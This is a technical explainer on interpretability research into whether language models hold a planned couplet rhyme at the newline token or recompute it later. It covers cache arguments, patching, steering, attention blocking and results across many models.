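# Whether language models store a response plan once or recompute it at every token

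## What does it mean to store a plan or to recompute it?

A language model writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, but much of what it writes has to fit something that comes later. For example, an article has to agree with the noun after it, and a line of verse has to lead to a rhyme. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity often carries information about text it has not yet written, such as a rhyme word, an answer or the length of a reply. Researchers studying "latent" or "implicit" planning ask whether the model uses that information. A narrower question is how the information, once it first appears, reaches the point where the model writes the word. The model might work it out once and keep it, or work it out again as it goes.

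The best-known example is a couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the rhyme. Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues found features (directions in the model's internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line had begun. This went against the initial guess at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. So "rabbit" is in some sense present before the model writes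 "His", which raises the question of where it is while the model writes "hunger was like a".

### How information moves from one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position in the sequence, and every layer of the network adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the vector as initially holding little information beyond which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every possible next token.

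Two kinds of component do the adding. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work within a single position. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the part that matters most here. Each attention head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position *p* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *p*, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

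$$\text{head}_p=\sum_{j\le p}\alpha_{pj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{pj}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_p\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of a key vector. The sum never reaches past *p*. A change at one position can therefore alter hidden states there and at later positions, and never at earlier ones. Depth matters too. A head in layer 21 reads what earlier positions contained after layer 20, so if the model works out "rabbit" at the newline only in layer 20, later tokens can read it from layer 21 upwards and no lower.

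Since the keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, the software saves them in a key-value cache. To predict the token after "starving", the model computes one new stack of hidden states at the position of "starving". The only information this computation receives from earlier steps is the token "starving" itself and the saved keys and values.

### Why clearing the cache changes nothing

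It is tempting to picture the cache as the memory in which the plan sits, and to test the picture by wiping it. The test cannot work. Before the first layer, the vector at position *p* depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Each later layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, at *p* and earlier positions, using fixed weights. By induction, every hidden state that nobody has edited is a function of the tokens so far,

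$$h_p^{(\ell)}=F_{\ell,p}(x_1,\dots,x_p),$$

and so is every key and value. Wipe the cache halfway through the second line, feed the text back in, and the model rebuilds each entry, including whatever it had at the newline about rabbits. The words written since then make no difference to that entry, because the newline cannot attend to them.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 by running the whole sequence from scratch at every step, always taking the most probable token. The outputs matched token for token in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. One of their shortcuts failed on Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a recent window of text. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell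 from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. The shortcut skipped the special handling of positions that those layers need, so it no longer carried out the same calculation, and its failure is not evidence against the argument.

Rounding is a more practical worry, because computers round as they add, and so the order of additions can change a result slightly. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model's forward pass (one run through all the layers) gives identical results for identical inputs, but the rounding can change with the number of requests a server handles together. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and cache-free generation in three models. At 32-bit precision, no token changed in 600 examples per model. At 16-bit precision, the paper reports a flip rate of about 1% in one experiment. In another, it reports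 that all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged, with gaps between the predicted distributions roughly a hundred times as large as in the first. Rounding alone hardly explains gaps that large, and a difference between the two code paths seems more likely. The 32-bit result is the relevant one for the argument, and it is consistent with the algebra.

"The plan is a function of the prompt" is therefore true however the model plans, so it isn't evidence for or against any account of planning. Here, a plan is "recomputed" when a later position computes it again instead of reading it from the newline's states. Rebuilding the cache doesn't count, because it recomputes those states at the newline, where later tokens can read them as before.

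Another experiment by Qasim and colleagues shows that the functional argument settles little. They ran one prompt asking for the capital of Australia and another asking what language people speak in France, then replaced the hidden states at one layer of the France run with those from the Australia run. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose, with output probabilities identical to those of the Australia run. Because they replaced the whole state at once, the model could hardly have answered differently, and the result doesn't show which position the answer depended on.

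With sampling, the prompt does not fully determine the response. The forward pass ends in a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step draws one at random. The draw affects later positions only through the token it selects. Suppose someone runs the carrot prompt a hundred times with sampling on. The newline's hidden states are the same in every run, apart from rounding differences. If some couplets end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", the difference comes from the draws, and before the last word, the only record of those draws is the earlier words of the second line. A plan at the newline can therefore set the probability of each ending, and even make one nearly certain, but it cannot contain the results of later draws.

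### What counts as planning

Finding "rabbit" at the newline leaves open which earlier computations the later tokens depend on. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning. Probes also pick up information that a model never uses.

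Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. But it would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it need not be planning backward.

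*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning a little differently, as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later word. It requires these representations to help cause the word only in its definition of *successful* planning. The planned content can be as loose as a family of rhymes. We can combine Hanna and Ameisen's causal test with this wider notion of content to get two usable definitions. Forward planning means that an early representation causes a specific later word or property. Backward planning means that the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the goal. In the couplet, backward planning would mean that the plan to end on "rabbit" is part of why the model wrote "like a starving". There is some sign of this. As Maar and colleagues retell the case, suppressing the "rabbit" features produced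 "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

Neither definition specifies where later tokens get their information. The newline's representation of "rabbit" might guide every word of the second line. Or the model might recompute "rabbit" at "was" and again at "like", using each result to predict the next word.

### Four accounts of where "rabbit" comes from

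The interpretability researcher Pochinkov has tried to split the vague notion of planning into separate axes. One of them, consistency, is whether the model decides once what to do or re-evaluates at each step. Steady behaviour is compatible with both. A model that recomputed its rhyme at every word could well arrive at "rabbit" each time, because the first line never changes, and its behaviour would look just as steady as that of a model that had fixed the word at the newline.

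On the **stored plan** account, the model computes "rabbit" at the newline, and later tokens read it from there through attention. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, describes something close to this in small open models. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that particular attention heads sustain and no later layer corrects. A stored plan doesn't have to be that rigid, because later layers could read it and still override it.

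A **stored constraint** is a requirement held at an earlier position, here the sound of "grab it". It is less than a plan because the model chooses a word that meets the requirement only when it is about to write that word. Hanna and Ameisen traced a circuit of this kind in the Qwen3 models. After a first line ending in "stayed", the model starts its second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the "-ayed" sound, and the model ends on "laid".

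With a **recomputed plan**, the model represents "rabbit" before the end of the line, but each later position that uses the word derives it again from "carrot", "grab it" and the need for a rhyme, without reading an earlier representation of "rabbit". The distinction from a stored constraint is blurry, because in both accounts later tokens read information from the first line. The accounts differ in how fully worked out that information is, and in whether a particular word guides the middle of the line. Ma and Rui (2026) report in *Where's the Plan?* that most of the models they tested rely on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line, which would fit either account.

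A **text-carried effect** needs no lasting internal representation of the plan. Something early leads the model to write "like a starving", and those words then make a hungry animal the likely continuation. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports the kind of pattern we would expect from such an effect. In a task where models generated random samples, their internal activity predicted future tokens better as more of their own output accumulated in the context. The share of variance explained rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1.0 for a Qwen model. This correlation doesn't show how much of the increase was caused by the text.

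The accounts would predict different results if we stopped the model just after "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only one thing for the last step.

| Account | Turn "rabbit" into "habit" at the newline | Change the rhyme sound held at the end of line one | Change the written words to "His hunger was a powerful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | The ending shifts towards "habit" | Little change, since the newline already holds a word | "Rabbit" keeps its pull, against the sense of the line |
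| Stored constraint | Little change, since the required sound is intact | The ending takes the new sound | Some word that rhymes and fits, probably "habit" |
| Recomputed plan | Little change, since later tokens do not read it | The model derives a different word | The model derives a new word, probably "habit" |
| Text-carried effect | Little change this late; possibly a large one before the line began | Little change, as far as the words settle the ending | The ending follows the new words |

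A real model may fit more than one row. The text-carried account cannot explain the couplet's ending by itself, because "wolf" would follow "like a starving" just as well as "rabbit", so the model also needs information about the rhyme. The architecture makes such mixtures easy, since one attention head can draw on both the newline and "grab it" in the same step, and the residual stream adds up the outputs of many heads. The last word may then depend on a stored "rabbit", the rhyme sound and "starving" together, and removing one of them may change very little if the others are enough to produce it.

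The mixture may vary from prompt to prompt as well. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. The mixture may also depend on how much text is considered. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of the information in hidden states about upcoming paragraphs, found that a small Llama model typically makes or refines its "plan" at the paragraph break. A model could store one plan for a whole paragraph and still make a new one at the next break.

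## What can an edit at one position show that an edit at every position cannot?

Researchers edit a model's hidden states while it runs to change what it represents at the newline or at the end of the first line. A single-position edit changes the states at one token, while a persistent edit repeats the change at every token the model generates. Both can change which rhyme the model writes. But after a single-position edit, the new content reaches the end of the line only if the model carries it there. A persistent edit supplies that content again when the model chooses the rhyming word, so it can work even if the model has stored no plan.

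### What each edit changes

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different prompt. In one of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs, the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. "Fright" is the source word, the word in the context that sets the constraint. A planning site is a position and layer where replacing the hidden state redirects the planned content, and the newline after "fright" is a candidate. To test the newline at layer 30, a researcher runs the "fear" prompt, saves the newline's state after that layer, and replaces the newline's state in a run on the "fright" prompt with the saved one. The model then writes the second line with no further edits.

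From layer 31 upwards, later tokens attend to newline keys and values computed from the new state, but in layers 1 to 30 they still attend to the old ones. The newline's own attention heads above layer 30 may also copy the old rhyme back from "fright". Patching the newline after every layer removes both leftovers, because each patch overwrites whatever those heads have just copied, and the newline's keys and values are then exactly those of the "fear" run. Later tokens can still attend to "fright" directly at every layer. As a side effect, if the newline is the last token of the prompt, the patch can directly change the first word of the second line, because the model predicts that word from the newline. The word then becomes context for the words after it.

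A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state. The usual recipe takes the mean state at position *i* and layer *ℓ* over many prompts with the new rhyme and subtracts the mean over prompts with the old one:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell,i}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{new}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{old}},\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\ell,i}$$

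α sets the strength of the vector. Ma and Rui averaged over 100 prompts per rhyme and Maar and colleagues over 85, and both set α to 1.5. Adding the vector at a single token changes much the same information available to later tokens as a one-layer patch does, except that the vector is added to the old state instead of replacing it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors for use on only a few prompt tokens, and say such edits work mainly by changing the key-value cache.

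If researchers add the vector at every generated token, it also enters the state from which the model predicts the next word. It then passes through the remaining layers to the output without any later token having to read it. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that the effects also build up, since each new token receives the vector and reads earlier tokens that received it too.

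Their alternative is to edit the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. At every layer, they add one vector to the key and another to the value of a single prompt token:

$$K_\ell^{*}=K_\ell+c^{k}S_\ell^{k},\qquad V_\ell^{*}=V_\ell+c^{v}S_\ell^{v}$$

The *S* terms are again mean differences, here between keys and between values, and the *c* terms set the strength. The new key changes how strongly later tokens attend to the position, and the new value changes what they read from it. Since the model has already computed these entries, no layer can amplify or undo the change at that position. The edit also comes too late to alter what the model predicted at that token. Belitsky and colleagues wanted to induce step-by-step reasoning from the first word, so they append a neutral token that can read the edited entry. For a couplet, leaving that token out might be better. The first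 word of the second line would then stay the same, and any change in the rhyme would have to start with later tokens reading the newline.

Blocking attention stops later tokens from reading the states at a position without changing those states. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by setting the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from reading the subject's tokens. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when the block covered middle-to-upper layers. They blocked windows of five or nine layers. If only one layer were blocked, heads in the next layer could read the same information, which is why *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained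 on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) also blocks more than one.

Blocking a later token's attention to the newline in every layer still leaves indirect routes open, because a token in between may already have attended to the newline and passed its content on. The block also raises the attention weights on the other positions, so it changes more than the targeted connection. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each block with blocks on other connections in the same layers.

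Path patching changes what travels along one chosen route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The input *x* then reaches the output by four paths, and the method gives each path its own copy:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

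If only *x*₃ comes from the new prompt, new content passes through both layers in turn, while the other three paths carry the old content. Ma and Rui applied this idea in two stages. First, they ran the "fright" prompt with only the source word's state replaced, and saved what certain attention heads wrote at the newline. Then they ran the unmodified "fright" prompt and inserted those saved outputs at the newline. Later tokens could still attend to the old source word, so any change in the rhyme had to come from what those heads carried to the newline.

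### A worked example with two routes

Suppose that at a later token, the new rhyme's score minus the old rhyme's is 2*p* + 3*s*, where *p* represents the content of the planning site and *s* the content of the source word. Each is +1 if it supports the new rhyme and −1 if it supports the old. The model writes the new rhyme when the total is positive.

| Edit | *p* | *s* | Preference | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
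| None | −1 | −1 | −5 | Old |
| Planning site only | +1 | −1 | −1 | Old |
| Source word, after the site has copied it | −1 | +1 | +1 | New |
| Source word, before the site copies it | +1 | +1 | +5 | New |
| Add 6 at each generated token | −1 | −1 | −5 + 6 = +1 | New |

Editing the planning site moves the preference by 4 of the 10 points that separate the two rhymes, which isn't enough to change the most probable line. A researcher who looks only at that line would conclude that the site has no effect. If we treat the preference as the log-odds between the two rhymes, the edit raises the chance of the new rhyme from 0.7% to 27%, a change that sampling could detect.

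The two source-word edits differ only in depth. In a low layer, the newline has not yet read the source word, so it will copy the new rhyme. In a high layer, it already holds the old one. Both edits succeed, but the early one is 4 points stronger because it also works through the newline. So if patching "fright" early redirects the rhyme, that doesn't show that later tokens read "fright" directly, because the whole effect could have passed through a plan at the newline.

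Now compare a model that stores nothing at the newline and relies only on the source word, so its preference is 5*s*. This preference also starts at −5, and adding 6 at each generated token also raises it to +1. The persistent edit therefore gives the same result in both models. Patching the newline distinguishes them, because it raises the preference to −1 in the model that uses the newline but leaves it at −5 in the other.

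### What a success shows

If an edit at the newline alone redirects the rhyme, and the controls are sound, then content at that position can affect a word several tokens later. This is evidence against accounts in which later tokens never use the newline. It does not yet show that the model stored a plan for a particular word, because the edit may have swapped only a rhyme sound. It also does not show that the last token used the newline directly. Tokens in between may have copied the content, or the edit may have changed the first few words, which then led to a different ending.

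Holding the words fixed rules out influence through the written text. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, takes a line that the unedited model wrote, edits one position at a time, and measures the probability of the target word in the final slot. Any effect must then travel through hidden states. Blocking the last token's attention to the newline would test whether an effect from the newline travels directly or through the positions in between. Without such controls, behaviour alone does not show how an effect travels. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, find that steering a single token can have effects well after the steering stops, but say that their experiments do not distinguish a lasting internal state from influence through the written text.

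If a late edit to the source word succeeds, as in the third row of the table, later tokens can get the rhyme without using the newline, though the model may still use the newline when it is available. A successful persistent edit shows only that the vector can push the output towards the new rhyme. This confirms that the vector carries the right content, so a researcher can then add it at the newline alone. If blocking attention to the newline makes the rhyme fail, and comparable blocks elsewhere do not, the model was relying on that connection in an otherwise ordinary run.

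### Why an edit can fail at a site that matters

A failed edit at one position is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may not use that position, or the information may also reach later positions by a route that bypasses it, as in the worked example. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline was somewhat less effective than steering at the source word, and they conjecture that some information bypasses the newline and flows straight from the source word to later positions.

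Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such cases to an OR gate, in which either route is enough and so each looks unnecessary when tested alone. Maar and colleagues saw something like this in Gemma 3 27B, which still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either position but not when they blocked both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also patching in the opposite direction, which here means inserting the rhyme at one position in a prompt without it and checking whether that is sufficient. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Backup components that take over after an edit also hide the role of the edited component.

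The edit may also be too weak. In Jacopin's replication of the rhyme-steering method, the length of the steering vector was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in the 3B model and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so a multiplier of 1.5 means something different in each. Comparing positions is just as awkward. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses strengths of up to 50 at the last prompt token of a Gemma model, but only up to 3 when it steers all tokens. Zhu and Zhu derive a rough exchange rate for a single attention head. To match a vector of strength λ at a set of positions *S* by editing position *j* alone, the strength should be

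$$\beta^{*}=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j}$$

where *a* is the attention each position receives before the edit. If the newline gets a tenth of the head's attention and the edited positions together get half, the edit at the newline has to be five times as strong. The match is exact only if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. Still, a vector that works at every token and fails at the newline may simply be too weak there.

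Sample size also limits what an edit at one position can show. Jacopin patched the newline at every layer, sampled 1,260 lines and found no reliable shift in the rhyme. The experiment could detect a shift in about 1.4% of lines, so a large effect is very unlikely in that setting, but a smaller one is still possible.

Increasing the strength of an edit can push the state outside the range that ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of edit do this, including mean-difference edits, and they note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. The change is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the state. But it may break the computation that would have used the content, or it may produce the expected rhyme by activating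 a pathway that ordinary text never activates. A whole-state patch is safer in one respect, because the model produced that state on a real prompt. Even so, no ordinary text would combine the newline state from the "fear" run with the word "fright".

It is unclear how often this misleads researchers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and checked which successful edits depended on them. Two common measures of how far an edited state lies from natural ones were little use for spotting these cases, as neither scored above 0.62 on any task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on unusual activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one type of edit, which the researchers had optimised while keeping it away from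 the directions that normally carry the answer. Plain patching therefore looks fairly safe in the smaller models, while heavily optimised edits deserve more suspicion. In their own work, Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the newline's content in ordinary generation or only responds to it when somebody inserts it.

### Controls

Ma and Rui ran two controls at the source word, replacing the hidden state with either a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about warm, sunny weather. Both controls produced the target rhyme at rates near zero, with an upper confidence bound of 17% at any layer, while real patches peaked at 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on one prompt pair. This rules out generic disruption as the cause, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because neither replacement contains anything about "fear" and a damaged line would seldom hit that rhyme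 by luck. The zero vector is also a poor test of whether the model needs a position. As *reward-lens* (2026) notes, replacing a state with zeros necessarily takes the model outside its normal range, so a broken rhyme could just reflect the damage.

Jacopin's controls are more demanding. The donor and recipient poems are identical up to the last word of the third line, so the patch can carry over little besides that word and its rhyme. Patching a poem with its own state changed no probability by more than about one part in 70 million. A donor ending in a different word with the same rhyme did not significantly change the rate of correct rhymes (114 lines in 420, against 136). A patch in the middle of the third line should have no effect, because the poems are still identical up to that point. An earlier version of the code failed this check, which exposed a bug. The new line opened with the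 donor's rhyme word 33 times in 1,260 with the newline patch, against 4 without it, which suggests that the patch did affect the model.

A random direction is the natural control for steering. Jacopin took prompts that stop just before the rhyme word, added randomly chosen features at each position in turn, and recorded the probability of the word each feature most promotes. In Gemma 2 2B, all ten features had their largest effect at the last position, as did nine of ten in Llama 3.2 1B and six of ten in Qwen3-0.6B. The effects were tiny, with the best random feature in Gemma giving its word a probability of 0.0000036, against 0.48 for the real rhyme feature. The choice of feature therefore affects the size of the effect but has little influence on where it peaks, because an edit next to the output has a short path to the next word whatever its content. An edit at every position always includes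 the last one, so its success cannot show where the model selected the rhyme.

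## At which token is a planned rhyme held?

The two obvious places for a model to hold a couplet's planned rhyme are the last word of the first line, which sets the sound, and the newline after it. Researchers have edited the hidden state at one or both places in more than two dozen models. In most of these models, an edit at the last word changes the rhyme, while an edit at the newline has almost no effect. The known exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in which an edit at the newline alone can change how the next line ends.

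### The newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "rabbit". They used a transcoder, a second network they had trained to rewrite the model's activity as 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. With it, they graphed which features raised or lowered others on the way to the output. Features for the sound of the rhyme appear in the graph on the "it" of "grab it". These raise the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline, which then raise features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

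The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Claude, so the researchers also edited Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They made this edit at each token in turn and measured the probability of a different last word. Only the edit at the newline had an effect.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the second line again. The new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the unedited line ended in "night" and the edited one was "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the injected content overrode the rhyme. Later tokens must have received something close to a particular word, rather than only a new rhyme sound, because many words rhyme with "green"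 and the model kept ending on that one.

When Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 new lines under each edit to the carrot couplet, the words before the rhyme also changed, and the structure of the line shifted to suit its new ending. They also drew a second graph, for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit", and found that the same "rabbit" features on the newline increased the activity of features for comparisons. This is backward planning from a single position, and it is the clearest reported case of a stored plan.

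The position sweep covers one poem, and as Jacopin points out, Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for the strength of the edit. The sweep also edited features for whole words rather than rhyme sounds. Injecting "green" at "it" had no effect, which suggests that later tokens do not get a planned word from that position, but they might still get the rhyme sound from it. Testing this would require changing the rhyme sound at "it" after the newline token has copied that sound.

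### Patching two positions in fourteen models

Outside researchers cannot edit Claude, so Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They wrote five pairs of first lines, which end in doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. The words in each pair mean much the same thing, so swapping them changes the sound more than the meaning. As the paper lists them, the prompts also supply the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". These words are identical in both versions, so a patch cannot redirect the rhyme merely by changing how the line opens.

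For each pair, Ma and Rui ran the first prompt with a hidden state from the second and sampled 20 completions. They used a pronouncing dictionary to determine which endings counted as the new rhyme. One successful patch from "fright" to "fear" produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how many of the 100 completions per model ended with the new rhyme when they patched one position at every layer.

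| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

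Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Its two figures can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate experiments. When the last word carries the new rhyme from the first layer on, the newline copies it, so the 85% includes any effect that passes through the newline. The 67% is more informative because in those runs the last word still carried the old rhyme at every layer and later tokens could attend to it, yet two thirds of the lines used the rhyme carried by the newline.

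Ma and Rui slightly overstate the result when they describe this as the only model whose confidence interval for the newline excludes zero. Three Qwen3 models reached 7%, with intervals of 3% to 14%. The new rhymes in those models may have occurred by chance, or the newline may have a small effect there. Either way, the gap between 7% and 67% is large.

The newline contains information about the rhyme in several models that show no sign of using it. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe on the newline did far better, and in the largest model of each family it also clearly beat a probe on the token after the newline. In Gemma-3, the newline's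 advantage over that token grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore also have information about the rhyme at the newline, yet patching the newline changed 1% and 2% of their endings, respectively. Perhaps the newline just routinely attends to the word before it, and nothing later depends on the result.

### The shift near layer 30

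Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, shows the rhyme moving from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30. Over the same layers, patching the newline becomes more effective, peaking at 63% in layer 33. The interval around that peak is wide, 48% to 78%, because the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the comma between the last word and the newline, which is a separate token in Gemma, had almost no effect at any layer.

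When the last word is patched above layer 30, the newline has already copied the old rhyme, and later tokens mostly follow the newline. A late edit like this worked in the previous section's two-route example because the source word had the larger weight, but in Gemma-3-27B the newline seems to have the larger weight. Patching the newline at layer 33 alone did nearly as well as patching it at all 62 layers, so most of what later tokens take from the newline must come from layers above 33.

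Ma and Rui saw no such crossover in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where they report high rates at the last word across the layers and rates near zero at the newline. The high rates must end before the final layer, since no attention head is left to read a change made after it. Steering vectors produced the same pattern in all three models, with newline steering in Gemma-3-27B reaching 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40.

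Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from "fright" to the newline. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline made no measurable difference. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention each paid from the newline to the last word. The top three gave it between 95% and 99% of their attention. Replacing those three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines. Three of the five are in layer 28 and two in layer 30, which matches the depth of the crossover.

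The two-stage path patching described in the previous section is a stricter version of the test, because it lets through only what those heads read from the last word. It gave 57%, about 90% of the 63% that came from replacing the newline's whole state at its best layer. Randomly chosen heads gave zero, as did heads chosen for attending to the comma. The 90% is a rough figure because it comes from five prompt pairs, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Adding more heads weakened the patch, to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen, and it isn't clear why.

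Replacing the MLP outputs at the newline never produced the new rhyme. So the MLPs do not bring the rhyme to the newline, as expected, since they work within one position. They could still change it once it arrives, for example by turning the sound of "fear" into the word "appear", and the path-patching runs allowed the MLPs above layer 30 to do this. The experiment therefore shows how the rhyme reaches the newline, but not what the newline holds afterwards.

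### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues compared the same two positions in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They defined ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-air", made 20 pairs of them, and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair while adding a steering vector at one token. Adding the vector at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in the middle layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

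The two studies agree about Gemma3 27B despite using different prompts and edits, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Together they also cast doubt on the idea that models start to use the newline once they are large enough, because Gemma2 9B uses it, while Gemma-3-12B gave 0% in Ma and Rui's test and Llama-3.1-70B gave 2%. Tokenization may contribute, since Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following newline as one token and Gemma-3 keeps them apart. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them apart and show no effect at the newline. Nobody has yet identified what Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B have in common that the others lack.

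Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line of the couplet, when no rhyme is due. They built a steering direction from this feature and one for "-eep" words, and added it at the newline after a line ending in "weep". The model ended the next line with an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for "-ight" words, but it doesn't become active on the newline, and steering there has little effect.

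### Does the newline hold a sound or a word?

Counting rhymes cannot show whether a model has stored a planned word or only a rhyme constraint that has moved one or two tokens forward. If the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B copy only the sound of "fear", the newline token holds a constraint, and the model may not choose "appear" until much later.

In a small experiment, Maar and colleagues built newline vectors to push the model towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, and applied them after a first line ending in "tight". If the newline held only the rhyme sound, steering there should not favour one word over the other. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Both effects were weaker than those of steering between rhyme families.

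The newline in Gemma3 27B therefore seems to hold more than the rhyme's sound, but the evidence is thin because the vectors came from a handful of prompts and the test used one first line. A vector for "night" may also encode darkness or evening, which would make "night" a more natural ending even if the model had not already selected that word. Claude 3.5 Haiku differs at least in degree, since an injected word could stop the line from rhyming at all.

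### Blocking attention in Gemma3 27B

Patching and steering insert foreign content, so they don't show whether Gemma3 27B uses the newline in normal operation. Maar and colleagues' attention-blocking test inserts nothing, and in that test the model rhymed well unless attention to both the last word and the newline was blocked.

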